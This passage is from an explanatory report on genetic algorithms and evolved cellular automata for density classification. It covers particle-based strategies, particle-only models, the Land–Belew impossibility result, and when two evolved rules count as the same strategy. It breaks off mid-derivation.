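# Evolved computing systems whose mechanisms no one designed, and when two of them count as the same solution

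## What a genetic algorithm selects and what it leaves open

A genetic algorithm is a computer search method modelled on biological evolution. It starts from a population of random candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one, and makes the next population by copying, mixing and slightly altering the candidates that scored well. John Holland first described the method in the 1960s and developed it with students and colleagues at the University of Michigan. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, lists uses including circuit layout, job scheduling, and models of immune systems and of arms races between species.

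Whoever runs the search defines success with a score that doesn't specify a method, so a run can end with a system that works well but that not even its makers understand. In *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das (1997) compared their position to that of biologists studying the products of natural evolution: "we do not specify what solution evolution is supposed to create". Finding the mechanism, meaning the parts and interactions that produce the behaviour, starts after the search has ended. Two runs can also produce systems that perform equally well but look nothing alike inside, and it is then unclear whether they are one solution or two.

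### One generation by hand

*Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999), a textbook on neural networks, gives an example with a population of four candidates. Each is a whole number from 0 to 15 written as four bits, and the aim is to find the number with the highest score. The scores fit the formula 64 − (x − 7)², which peaks at x = 7.

| Candidate | Bits | Number x | Score | Chance in each draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
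| A | 0001 | 1 | 28 | 18.5% |
| B | 1001 | 9 | 60 | 39.7% |
| C | 1111 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 0110 | 6 | 63 | 41.7% |

*Selection* comes first. The algorithm draws four parents at random, and a candidate's chance in each draw is its score divided by the total score, 151. The same candidate can be drawn more than once. In the textbook example, the algorithm draws A, B, D and D, so C has no offspring.

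*Crossover* cuts two parents at the same place and swaps the pieces after the cut. Suppose A (0001) pairs with one copy of D (0110) and the cut falls after the third bit. The children are 0000 and 0111. If B (1001) pairs with the other copy of D and the cut falls after the second bit, the children are 1010 and 0101.

*Mutation* then flips each bit with a small probability; Mitchell gives 0.001 as a typical value. A flip would be rare in a population this small, but suppose mutation flips the third bit of 1010, producing 1000.

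The new population stands for the numbers 0, 7, 8 and 5, with scores of 15, 64, 63 and 60. The average has risen from 37.75 to 50.5, and 0111 is the best possible answer. The child 0000 scored lower than both its parents, which is normal, because the procedure works as long as good candidates leave more offspring on average.

Real searches vary in their details, but they use larger populations and run for 50 to 500 generations or more. In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das ranked 100 candidates, copied the best 20 unchanged and bred 80 new ones from those 20.

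The new string 1000 and the earlier string D, 0110, both score 63, because they represent 8 and 6, which are equally far from 7. Selection therefore gives them the same chance of reproducing, even though they differ in three of their four bits.

### Genotype, behaviour and fitness

Mutation and crossover change a string called the *genotype*. A system's behaviour is what its genotype makes it do, which biologists would call part of its phenotype, and its *fitness* is the score for that behaviour. In one of Mitchell's examples, a robot has up to 100 moves to get from the entrance of a room to the exit. Two bits encode each move (forward, backward, left or right), so the genotype is a string of 200 bits. The behaviour is the path the robot takes, and the fitness depends on how close to the exit it stops. Two robots that take opposite routes but stop at the same spot have the same fitness.

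Information is lost at both steps. In *Evolutionary dynamics on multiple scales*, Hu, Payne and colleagues (2012) write that in evolved programs, many genotypes commonly produce the same phenotype, and many phenotypes commonly have the same fitness. They therefore distinguish mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged from mutations that leave fitness unchanged. Here, a *neutral change* is a change to the genotype that leaves fitness unchanged, whether or not the behaviour changes.

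Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf (2022), in *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming*, studied a system small enough that its possible programs and functions can be counted. Each genotype is a program of six instructions that reads three true-or-false inputs and returns one true-or-false output. With 200 possible instructions, there are 200⁶, or 6.4 × 10¹³, programs. Three such inputs have only eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions, and on average 250 billion programs compute each one. When the researchers sampled single mutations, 73.8% left the function unchanged.

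Fitness in this system is the number of input combinations, out of eight, on which a program gives the wrong answer. Different functions can therefore have the same fitness, and a program with four errors could be computing any of 70 functions. A perfect score identifies the function but not the program, because every program that computes the target function gets that score.

Some possibilities are more likely than others. In a random sample of a billion programs, about 109 million always returned "false", and only 772 computed one of the harder target functions. Seventeen functions did not appear at all. Functions that need longer programs were computed by far fewer programs and were harder for evolution to find. So the encoding partly determines what the score leaves open, and two runs might reach the same solution because many programs compute it.

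### Levels of description

The usual terms for these questions come from David Marr, who studied vision in the 1970s and argued that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. His example was a cash register. The *computational* level covers what the register computes and why. It adds, and addition suits shopping because, for instance, the order of the goods should not affect the bill. The *algorithmic* level covers how it represents numbers and how it adds them, say as decimal digits, from right to left, carrying when a column exceeds nine. The *implementational* level is the physical machinery, whether gears or transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the register's algorithm using different machinery. A register that worked in binary would produce the same totals with a different algorithm.

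For evolved systems, the fitness function constrains the computational level and leaves the algorithmic and implementation levels free. This report uses *strategy* for the algorithmic level, meaning the steps by which a system does its task, without the details of its parts. Most evolved systems exist only in simulation, and the chip running the simulation is the same for every candidate, so *implementation* here means the system's own wiring, parameters and moment-to-moment activity.

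Marr's scheme has critics. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) raises the complaint that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and notes rival schemes that split the algorithmic level in two. The scheme is still useful because people who disagree about whether two systems are "the same" are often talking about different levels. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion over whether trained networks reach common solutions to people mixing up these levels.

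### When two systems count as the same

Mathematicians call a way of counting things as the same an *equivalence relation* if it meets three conditions. Everything is the same as itself; if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A; and if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. An equivalence relation sorts a collection into groups that do not overlap, called *equivalence classes*. Similarity fails the third condition, because one controller's score may be within 1% of a second's, and the second's within 1% of a third's, while the first and third are nearly 2% apart.

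Three criteria matter for comparing evolved systems:

- **Same outputs on all inputs.** This ignores everything inside. It is also stricter than having the same score, since two systems can earn equal scores by failing on different inputs.
- **Same strategy.** The systems go through the same steps under some stated description that drops the details. Change the description and the classes may change with it.
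- **Same implementation up to relabelling.** The parts of one system match the parts of the other one to one, with the same kinds of part, parameters and connections. If someone swaps two neurons in a network and takes all their connections along, the list of weights changes and the network does not.

Systems with the same implementation also have the same strategy and outputs. Systems with the same strategy usually produce the same outputs, but they can make different mistakes if the strategy is described loosely.

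Exclusive-or makes a good test case. It is the function of two inputs, a and b, whose output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two inputs allow only 16 functions in all, and *Robustness to Faults Promotes Evolvability* describes an exhaustive study of 2²⁸ (about 268 million) four-gate circuits that share those 16 functions among them, so there is no shortage of ways to compute any one. Take these two:

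- The *exclusion circuit* checks that at least one input is 1, checks that they are not both 1, and requires both checks to pass: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b).
- The *case circuit* looks for "a without b", looks for "b without a", and accepts either: (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a).

The two circuits give the same output for all four input pairs, so any fitness function based only on outputs scores them equally. Their steps differ, which we can show by *ablation*, or disabling a part to see what the behaviour loses. Fixing either of the exclusion circuit's two checks at 0 makes its output always 0, which is wrong for two input pairs. Fixing either of the case circuit's two detectors at 0 makes its output wrong for only one pair.

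A circuit made of four NAND gates is harder to classify. (A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1.) The first gate takes a and b. The second takes a and the first gate's output, the third takes b and the first gate's output, and the fourth takes the outputs of the second and third. The second and third gates produce the case circuit's two signals, inverted. But the first gate computes "not both", which is one of the exclusion circuit's checks, and fixing its output at 0 has the same effect in both circuits.

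| Compared with the case circuit | Same outputs | Same strategy | Same implementation up to relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case circuit with its two branches swapped | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusion circuit | Yes | No | No |
| Four-NAND circuit | Yes | Depends on which signals the description keeps | No |

Trained systems can be ambiguous, just as textbook circuits can. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a very small neural network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute exclusive-or, and enumerated the explanations that fit it. They found 85 sub-networks that each computed exclusive-or on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent ways to read a sub-network's neurons as logic gates. They also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. They tried two of the 56 exclusive-or formulas of the depth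 they considered, and both fitted perfectly, in several places.

These counts overstate the number of rival strategies, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm located in different neurons as a conflicting explanation. The network is also tiny and performs only one task, and the number of explanations fell when they trained networks on several functions at once. Still, two different algorithms passed the same strict test on one network. Examining a system's internals therefore does not by itself identify a single strategy, and a claim that two systems share a strategy needs a stated description of that strategy and a test that the claim could have failed.

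### Gradient descent

Engineers train most neural networks by gradient descent instead of evolution. A network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a *loss* U measures how badly the network does on the training examples. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise as that weight increased. Training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Weight xᵢ changes at the rate −α ∂U/∂xᵢ, where the learning rate α scales the adjustment.

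Performance drives both gradient descent and genetic algorithms, and nobody specifies a mechanism in either. Gradient descent needs a loss whose slope it can compute, and it usually improves a single network with a fixed layout in small steps. A genetic algorithm needs only scores, so it can work on bit strings, programs or physical circuits, and crossover can move it far through the search space in one step.

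Neuroevolution and gradient descent nearly coincide in one special case. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, considered a single network whose weights all receive small random mutations of variance σ². If a mutation changes the loss by ΔU, the procedure keeps it with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)), so it always keeps improvements and sometimes keeps mutations that increase the loss, less often when β is large. They proved that as the mutations shrink, the weights follow gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2, plus random noise. The proof does not cover populations, crossover or mutations that rewire the network, which are most of what distinguishes a genetic algorithm.

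The noise can have a large effect. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained the same language model by a gradient method and by evolution strategies, a relative of the genetic algorithm that lacks crossover. At each step, their version of evolution strategies tried 30 random perturbations of the weights and moved the weights towards the ones that scored well. Both methods raised accuracy on an arithmetic task from about 20% to about 75%, but the evolved weights moved 87 times as far from the starting point as the gradient-trained weights, in a direction nearly at right angles to theirs. Hoy and colleagues attribute this to neutral change. In their account, most directions in weight space hardly affect the task, so the search moves randomly along them, and the squared distance it covers grows with the number of weights and steps.

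"Neutral" here means having no effect on the score in use. After training on four tasks in a row, the evolved model had lost 3.7 percentage points on a general-knowledge test not used in the training, while the other model had gained 0.8. When Hoy and colleagues blended the two sets of weights in various proportions, the blends performed about as well as the originals, so the two solutions are not isolated from each other, even though they are far apart. But both runs began from the same trained model, and the distance between weights describes their implementation, not whether the two models do arithmetic by the same steps.

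## Cellular automata that find the majority

Between 1994 and 1998, Rajarshi Das, Melanie Mitchell, James Crutchfield and Wim Hordijk, working mostly at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, used a genetic algorithm to evolve cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of simple cells that all update at once by the same rule, based only on each cell's near neighbours. Engineers had no general method for programming such a system, which has no central controller, so the group evolved the rules instead. They then tried to explain how the evolved automata worked, turned their explanation into a model, and compared its predictions with the automata's actual behaviour.

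### The task

Each cell is in state 0 or 1, which diagrams show as white or black, and the row closes into a ring so that every cell has neighbours on both sides. The automata have radius 3, meaning that a cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of the three cells on either side. These seven cells can form 2⁷ = 128 patterns, and a rule is a table that lists the next state for each pattern. The genotype is this table written as a string of 128 bits. There are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to try them all.

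The task is *density classification*. If more than half the cells start as 1s, every cell should turn to 1 and stay there; otherwise, every cell should turn to 0. The automaton has 2N steps to finish, where N is the number of cells. The researchers chose odd N to rule out ties. A row that ends with almost every cell at the right value gets no credit.

A cell can't count the 1s as an ordinary computer would, because it holds only one bit, which must also serve as its answer. Influence spreads by at most three cells per step, so cells on opposite sides of a 149-cell ring can't affect each other during the first 24 steps.

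Local majority voting, the obvious rule to try, fails at this task. Each cell takes whichever state is more common among the seven cells it depends on. When Crutchfield and colleagues tested the rule on 10,000 random rows at each of three ring sizes, it got none of them right. Patches that are mostly one colour become solid in that colour, and then the borders between them stop moving. A cell next to a border has four cells of its own colour in its neighbourhood (itself and the three behind it) and three of the other colour, so it doesn't change. A random row nearly always contains patches of both colours, and neither can grow.

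The researchers chose radius 3 because rules with smaller radii performed poorly. All 256 radius-1 rules score about 0.5 or less, no better than guessing. The best radius-2 rule from 300 runs of the genetic algorithm scored 0.58 on a ring of 149 cells and about 0.5 on longer rings.

### What 300 runs produced

Each run started from 100 random tables and lasted 100 generations. It used the selection scheme from the previous section, in which the best 20 survive and breed. In every generation the researchers drew 100 new starting rows of 149 cells and ran each rule on all of them. A rule's fitness was the fraction of rows it classified correctly. Mutation flipped each bit of the offspring with probability 0.016, or about two bits per table.

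The rows used to determine fitness were much easier to classify than those in the final test. For fitness, the researchers picked the fraction of 1s uniformly between 0 and 1, so many rows were nearly all 1s or nearly all 0s. For the test, they used 10,000 rows in which each cell was 0 or 1 with equal chance. The number of 1s in such a row of 149 cells is usually within about six of half, so most test rows were nearly evenly split. Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield explained in *A Genetic Algorithm Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata* (1994) that the search needed easy rows to make progress in early generations, but that these rows hindered it later, when most of the population could classify them.

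All 300 runs converged on one of three kinds of strategy. The scores below are for one example of each.

| Strategy | Runs | Score, 149 cells | Score, 599 cells | Score, 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 11 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Block-expanding | 280 | 0.643 | 0.513 | 0.502 |
| Particle | 9 | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |

A default rule turns almost every row to the same colour and is right half the time.

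A block-expanding rule also has a default colour. The one in the table turns every cell white unless the starting row contains a block of at least seven adjacent black cells, which then spreads until it fills the ring. This works to some extent because long black blocks are more common in mostly black rows, but it works badly on longer rings, where such a block is likely to appear by chance. In a row of evenly random cells, the probability of such a block is roughly 44% at 149 cells and 98% at 999. On the longest ring, the rule therefore turns almost every row black and does no better than a default rule.

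The performance of particle rules declines much less as the ring grows. These rules were also rare, and the first account, which used slightly different settings, counted only seven in 300 runs. Das and colleagues attribute much of this rarity to early specialisation. A rule that expands blocks of one colour gains fitness quickly, which makes it harder for its descendants to evolve equal treatment of the two colours. The fitness score did little to favour particle rules, since they and block-expanding rules both scored between 0.9 and 1.0 on the easy rows. The two strategies differ clearly in performance only on harder rows and longer rings.

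### Finding the parts

The 128 bits fully specify the best particle rule, but a reader can learn very little from them about how it works. Crutchfield and colleagues compare reading them to studying how a pocket calculator takes square roots by examining the equations of motion of its electrons. The rule takes dozens of steps to reach a decision, and many table entries act together during those steps, so no single entry determines the result.

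Summary statistics of the table are not much more informative. The project grew out of a dispute over work by Norman Packard, who had evolved automata for this same task and reported that they clustered around certain values of λ, the fraction of 1s in the table. Packard read this as support for the idea that complex computation requires a critical value of λ, at the "edge of chaos". The Santa Fe group traced the clustering to a peculiarity of Packard's genetic algorithm, and argued that good rules for this task must have λ near 1/2. The best particle rule fits this, with 1s in 63 of its 128 entries, but almost any table filled in at random also has λ near 1/2, and nearly all of those are useless for the task.

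The group turned instead to *computational mechanics*, a framework Crutchfield had developed for finding patterns in a system's behaviour and describing how the system stores and processes information. Its central concept is the *causal state*. Two possible pasts of a process belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could come next. Each causal state is therefore an equivalence class of pasts under the criterion "gives the same predictions as". Knowing the causal state is as good as knowing the whole past for predicting the future, and any coarser grouping would lose predictive information.

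The idea applies to space as well as time. When Rule 18, a radius-1 automaton, runs from a random start, every second cell over most of the row is 0 and the cells between are 0 or 1 at random, although the pattern looks like static. If we read such a stretch from left to right, the "past" is the cells already read. A 1 can only be on one of the free cells, so the cell after it must be 0, and the cell after that is free again. An unlimited number of pasts therefore fall into two causal states. If the past has an even number of 0s since the last 1, the next cell is 0, and if it has an odd number, the next cell is 0 or 1 with equal chance.

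The same two states can be used to find breaks in the pattern. A 1 after an even number of 0s is in a place where the pattern requires a 0. It marks a boundary between two stretches, one with its fixed 0s at even positions and the other with them at odd positions. In rule 18 these boundaries wander at random and disappear in pairs when they meet. Tracking them gives a short description of a diagram that looked like noise.

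Crutchfield and James Hanson call a patterned region of this kind a *regular domain*. Formally, it is a set of cell patterns with these properties:

- **Regular.** A machine with a finite number of internal states can recognise the patterns by reading one cell at a time.
- **Stable in time.** The automaton's rule turns any pattern in the set into another pattern in the set.
- **Uniform in space.** The same pattern can occur at any position. In terms of the machine, every state that keeps recurring can be reached from every other.

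The best particle rule has three easily visible domains: solid white, solid black, and a checkerboard. The checkerboard lasts because the rule table changes the centre of 0101010 from 1 to 0 and the centre of 1010101 from 0 to 1, so every cell in it flips at each step and the result is still a checkerboard.

With the domains known, the researchers filtered them out. They built a finite-state machine that reads each row, works out which domain it is in, and marks any cell that doesn't fit. It needs a few cells to get its bearings, so it may go round the ring a second time to label the cells it started with. In the filtered diagrams only thin lines remain, which are the boundaries between domains. A boundary that stays narrow as it moves or stands still is a *particle*. Six kinds appear in the best rule, with velocities in cells per step and positive numbers meaning rightward:

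| Particle | Domain on its left | Domain on its right | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | White | Black | Splits at once into γ and μ |
| β | Black | White | 0 |
| γ | White | Checkerboard | −1 |
| μ | Checkerboard | Black | +1 |
| δ | Checkerboard | White | −3 |
| η | Black | Checkerboard | +3 |

Particles collide when the domain between them shrinks to nothing. The product is whatever boundary belongs between the two domains that are left, or nothing at all if those domains are the same:

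| Collision | Domain that disappears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| β + γ | White | η |
| μ + β | Black | δ |
| η + δ | Checkerboard | β |
| η + μ | Checkerboard | No particle; all black |
| γ + δ | Checkerboard | No particle; all white |

The catalogue leaves out collisions of three particles at once.

Earlier designers had built automata that used moving signals, but they wrote the signals into the rule by hand, often with many states per cell. The evolved automata have only two states per cell, and their particles are by-products of the surrounding patterns. Crutchfield and colleagues place the particle description at Marr's algorithmic level, above the rule table and the raw rows of cells and below the statement of the task. They think Marr's account is incomplete because an automaton's representations arise from its own dynamics, so an analyst needs a formal definition of them to avoid seeing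 whatever they hope to see.

### How the particles settle the majority

A random row takes a few steps to form domains. The researchers use the term *condensation time* for the first step at which the row consists entirely of domains and the boundaries between them. After that, the particles carry out the rest of the computation.

For example, a ring of 149 cells might start with just two regions, one of 60 black cells and one of 89 white cells. Reading rightwards, the boundary from black to white is a stationary β, and the boundary from white to black is an α, which immediately splits into γ and μ. γ moves left through the white region and μ moves right through the black region, each at one cell per step, with a growing checkerboard between them. They approach the same β from opposite sides, and μ reaches it first, at step 60, because the black region is narrower.

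That collision removes the black region and produces δ, which moves left at three cells per step. Ahead of it, γ is also moving left, at one cell per step. The checkerboard between them is now 120 cells wide and shrinks by two cells per step, so δ catches γ after another 60 steps. They annihilate at step 120, leaving the whole ring white, which is the correct answer. If the white region had been the narrower one, γ would have reached β first and the mirror image of these events would have turned the ring black.

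Because the particles travel at equal speeds, their arrival times show which width is greater without any cell having to count. The faster particle then spreads the result.

Most rows have many regions, so most comparisons give only a local result. Suppose a white region W cells wide lies just to the left of a black region B cells wide, with more black to the left of the pair and more white to the right. If positions are measured from the α where the two regions meet, there is one β at −W and another at B.

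1. γ reaches the left-hand β at step W. The collision produces η, which moves right at speed 3, so at a later step t its position is −W + 3(t − W) = 3t − 4W.
2. μ reaches the right-hand β at step B. The collision produces δ, which moves left at speed 3, so its position is B − 3(t − B) = 4B − 3t.
3. The two meet when 3t − 4W = 4B − 3t, which gives t = 2(W + B)/3.
4. Putting that value of t into either expression gives the meeting place, 2(B − W).

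The η and δ collide and produce a new β, a stationary boundary 2(B − W) cells to the right of where the α began. For example, with W = 10 and B = 14, the first two collisions happen at steps 10 and 14. The η starts at −10 and moves 18 cells right in six steps, while the δ starts at 14 and moves six cells left in two steps. They meet at step 16, eight cells to the right of where the α began.

Before these events, 14 of the 24 cells between the two outer boundaries were black and 10 were white. Now 18 are black and 6 are white, so black's lead in this stretch has tripled from 4 cells to 12. The same algebra gives a tripling for any W and B, as long as neither region is more than twice as wide as the other. If B were greater than 2W, η would catch μ at step 2W, before μ had reached its own boundary, and the white region would vanish.

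The new β is still a border between black and white, so the result is not final yet. Its position depends on the outcome of the local comparison and affects the next comparison, which involves wider regions further apart. These comparisons continue at larger and larger scales until one colour fills the ring.

### Where the best rule goes wrong

On a sample of 10,000 rows, half with a white majority and half with a black one, the best rule classified 81% of the mostly white rows correctly and 74% of the mostly black ones. It took 81 steps on average to finish and never more than 227. When it fails, it almost always settles on the wrong colour rather than never settling.

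Crutchfield and colleagues found two kinds of error. One occurs before particles have formed. In their example, 48% of the cells start black, but by step 8 the row has condensed into black regions totalling 65 cells and white regions totalling 44. The particles then compare the sizes of these regions correctly, but the result is wrong because the regions no longer have the same majority as the starting row.

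The other kind is a fault in the comparison itself. In a row that was 52% black at the start, the condensed regions still favoured black, by 65 cells to 61. But some of the black regions were islands surrounded by white, and the particles cut them off one at a time, creating a white region large enough to take over. As the tripling in the derivation above shows, a local win adds cells to the winner's total, so the order and grouping of the comparisons can affect the result. Longer rings have more regions and more chances for such mistakes, which is how the researchers explain the fall in the rule's score from 0.775 at 149 cells to 0.728 at 999.

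### A model with nothing but particles

This explanation is plausible, but so far it rests on pictures. It might leave out something important, such as activity inside the domains or details of the cells near a boundary. *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata* (Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell, 1998) tests it with a model that simulates the particles without using a table to update cells. If the particles carry out the computation, the model should succeed about as often as the automaton does.

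To build the model, they ran an automaton on 10,000 random rows up to the condensation time and recorded how often each domain and boundary followed another along the ring. They used those frequencies to generate new random arrangements of particles. The model then uses simple geometry to calculate which two particles will meet first and replaces them with the product in the catalogue. It repeats these steps until no particles remain or time runs out, and gives the last domain as its answer.

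The model makes five simplifications:

- It ignores everything before condensation except the resulting mix of particles.
- Particles have no width.
- Only two particles can collide at a time.
- Collisions take no time.
- Where the product of a collision depends on exactly how the particles line up, the model picks one at random, using frequencies measured in the automaton.

Hordijk and colleagues applied this to five density rules from successive stages of a single run, averaging over ten sets of 10,000 trials.

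| Rule, in order of appearance | Measured score | Model's score | Average condensation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 10 steps |
| Second | 0.5145 | 0.5291 | 15 steps |
| Third | 0.5487 | 0.5405 | 34 steps |
| Fourth | 0.6923 | 0.7447 | 29 steps |
| Fifth | 0.7702 | 0.7689 | 12 steps |

For the best rule, the fifth, the gap is 0.0013, smaller than the variation between sets of trials. This rule differs in two of its 128 table entries from the rule whose particles are catalogued above. For the catalogued rule, Crutchfield and colleagues report 0.775 for both the automaton and its model.

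The model of the fourth rule clearly fails, with a success rate 0.052 too high, about ten times the spread between sets of trials. Crutchfield and colleagues traced the error to a fourth pattern that was missing from their catalogue and lasts a long time on some rows before dying out. A row containing this pattern does not count as condensed, so the model starts late on those rows. By then most of the competition is over, and the model gets the remaining stages right. The first simplification is harmless only when condensation happens quickly, before much has been decided.

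Most explanations of evolved systems have weaker evidence than this. The researchers got the velocities, collisions and particle frequencies from watching the automaton and didn't adjust them to match its score. The model could have been badly wrong, and in one case it was fairly wrong, for a reason the researchers could identify.

It is still a comparison of averages, and Hordijk and colleagues did not report whether the model and the automaton agree on individual starting rows. They couldn't have done so with this set-up, because the model generates its own particle arrangements instead of deriving them from starting rows. For the same reason, it is unclear from their paper how they decided which answer was right for a given arrangement. A more demanding test would start the model from the particles of an actual condensed row and check its answer against the automaton's.

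### Getting the cells to blink together

Particles also appeared when the group evolved rules for a different problem. In *Evolving Globally Synchronized Cellular Automata*, Das, Crutchfield and colleagues looked for a rule that makes the entire ring alternate between all 0s and all 1s from any starting row. Either phase is acceptable, so a rule fails only if it doesn't bring the cells into agreement.

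A simple rule gives each cell a 1 if all seven cells in its neighbourhood are 0, and a 0 otherwise. This makes a uniform ring blink as required. The rule synchronises random starting rows only 54% of the time at 149 cells and 2% of the time at 999, because separate regions start blinking out of phase and the borders between them persist. In 20 of 100 runs, the genetic algorithm found rules that synchronised all 10,000 test rows at each of three ring sizes.

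In the rule that the researchers examined most closely, the boundary between two out-of-phase regions lasts one step and then splits into two particles that move apart at one cell per step, with a zigzag pattern spreading between them. When particles from neighbouring borders meet, they can produce a faster pair that moves at three cells per step. The fast particles catch and annihilate the two remaining slow ones, and the region between the borders disappears into its surroundings. Das and colleagues found that the successful rules differed in their domains and particles but used similar strategies.

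The particle-only model is less accurate for this rule, scoring 0.9596 where the automaton scores 1.0000. This is partly because the model does not track the spacing within a domain. The zigzag pattern repeats every four cells, and 149 is not divisible by 4, so zigzag can never fill the automaton's ring, but the model sometimes ends in that state. The fifth simplification also matters here, because two of the particles can produce different results depending on how they line up, whereas every collision in the density rules has only one outcome.

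The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in the notebook entry *Particle-Based Computation* that particles seem to appear often when people evolve local rules for global tasks. This is not very surprising in a ring of two-state cells, because a moving boundary is one of the few ways to carry information across it.

### No rule gets every row right

The synchronising rules made no errors in testing, but every density rule misclassifies some rows. Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no two-state automaton with a fixed radius can classify every row correctly on rings of every size.

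A perfect rule, if one existed, would have to leave an all-white ring white and an all-black ring black. It could also never change which colour is in the majority, even for one step, because each row leads to the same final state as the row that follows it.

If this rule increases the number of black cells on some ring in one step, say from 10 to 11, we can lay many copies of that ring's pattern end to end on a much longer ring. We then fill the rest of the long ring with just enough solid white or solid black that white cells outnumber black ones by one. After one step, every copy has gained a black cell, while the solid filling has changed only near the two places where it meets the copies. With enough copies, the gains outweigh any losses there, and black is now in the majority. This contradicts the assumption that the rule is perfect. A rule that reduces the number of black cells fails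 in the same way with the colours exchanged.

So a perfect rule would have to keep the number of black cells constant at every step. But then a mixed row could never become all black or all white, as the task requires. This conflict applies to the best particle rule, which gains four black cells in the worked example above and could never finish without gains of that kind.

Changing the terms of the task makes a perfect solution possible. *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, by Henryk Fukś, uses two radius-1 rules in succession. The first, rule 184, moves each black cell one place to the right if that place is free, which keeps the number of black cells constant. After half as many steps as there are cells, the ring is a checkerboard interrupted only by blocks of the majority colour. The second, rule 232, is local majority voting, which now works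 because it spreads those blocks over the whole ring. The method is always right, but something outside the automaton has to count the steps and switch the rules. *A sequential solution to the density classification task using an intermediate alphabet* (2024) lists other workarounds, such as running several rows in parallel, and notes that a single radius-4 rule perfectly solves the related problem of deciding whether the number of black cells is odd.

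The remaining question for a single radius-3 rule is how high the score can go. In 1998 Crutchfield and colleagues thought that about 0.85 on 149 cells was close to the limit, but a rule found by Juillé and Pollack, who let the test rows evolve along with the automata, already scored 0.863. Cardoso and Balbi (2020), in *Explorando o uso de regras de correspondência condicional na busca evolutiva*, wrote that the best known rule was probably one that Wolz and de Oliveira published in 2008, with a score of about 0.8899. Laboudi (2020), in *Efficient Solutions of the Density Classification Task in One-Dimensional Cellular Automata*, reported rules that may do better, but they have radius 4 and so a table of 512 entries.

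In *Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces*, Wolz and de Oliveira found the record-holder along with a few thousand other rules that beat the previous best. The rules have different tables, but that doesn't settle whether they use thousands of different strategies or only a handful.

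## When two cellular automata use the same strategy

Some differences between rule tables are only a matter of labelling. Reflecting a rule makes it treat neighbours on the left as the original treated those on the right, so it does to any row what the original does to that row's mirror image. A row and its mirror image contain the same number of 1s, so both rules classify the same share of rows correctly. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout the table, in both the patterns and the outputs, makes the rule treat 1s as the original treated 0s, and vice versa.

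The colour swap preserves the score only if the test has as many mostly white rows as mostly black ones. Marques-Pita and Rocha, in *Conceptual Structure in Cellular Automata*, tested a rule called DMC, which differs in two table entries from the best particle rule in the previous section. DMC classified 84% of mostly white rows correctly and 70% of mostly black ones. The colour-swapped version would classify 70% of mostly white rows correctly and 84% of mostly black ones.

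Reflecting a rule, swapping its colours, or doing both gives an equivalent rule, so each equivalence class contains at most four tables. Counting each class once would reduce the few thousand high-scoring rules that Wolz and de Oliveira found to a quarter of their number at best, and any further reduction needs a looser criterion.

Some rules keep the same table when they are reflected and their colours are swapped at the same time. Marques-Pita and Rocha call such rules *process-symmetric*, and they handle both kinds of row equally well. Six of the nine high-scoring rules they discuss have this property. The other three came from evolutionary searches that worked directly on the bits of the table. Process symmetry pairs up the 128 patterns and requires opposite outputs within each pair, so a process-symmetric rule must output 1 for exactly 64 patterns. The best particle rule outputs 1 for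 63, so it lacks the property too.

### Checkerboard and stripes

Crutchfield and colleagues analysed two particle rules from different runs of the genetic algorithm. One is the rule from the previous section, which builds a checkerboard between white and black regions. The other builds stripes there instead, with one white cell followed by two black ones. The two rules have these particles:

| Particle | Checkerboard rule (left, right) | Velocity | Striped rule (left, right) | Velocity |
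|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | White, black | Splits into γ and μ | Black, white | Splits into γ and μ |
| β | Black, white | 0 | White, black | +1 |
| γ | White, checkerboard | −1 | Black, stripes | 0 |
| μ | Checkerboard, black | +1 | Stripes, white | +3/2 |
| δ | Checkerboard, white | −3 | Stripes, black | −3 |
| η | Black, checkerboard | +3 | White, stripes | +3 |

If we swap black and white and replace "checkerboard" with "stripes", the particles and their two-particle collisions match one to one. In both rules, for example, β and γ produce η, and η and δ produce a new β. Crutchfield and colleagues describe the striped rule's strategy as roughly the colour-swapped version of the other rule's.

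The particles' velocities differ between the two rules, which matters because both strategies depend on which region disappears first. In the checkerboard rule, γ and μ cross the white and black regions at one cell per step, so the narrower region disappears first. In the striped rule, the β particles also move, so how long a region lasts depends on the other particles' speeds relative to them. γ and a β close the black region at one cell per step, but μ gains on its β by only half a cell per step, so a white region lasts as long as a black region twice its width.

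The effect on a local comparison follows from the same kind of geometry as before. Suppose a black region B cells wide lies to the left of a white region W cells wide, with a β at each outer end. If we measure positions relative to the moving βs:

1. γ and the left-hand β meet at step B and produce η, which moves right at a relative speed of 2.
2. μ and the right-hand β meet at step 2W and produce δ, which moves left at a relative speed of 4.
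3. η and δ meet at step (3W + B)/2 and produce a new β, 3W − B cells to the right of where the left-hand β would have been.

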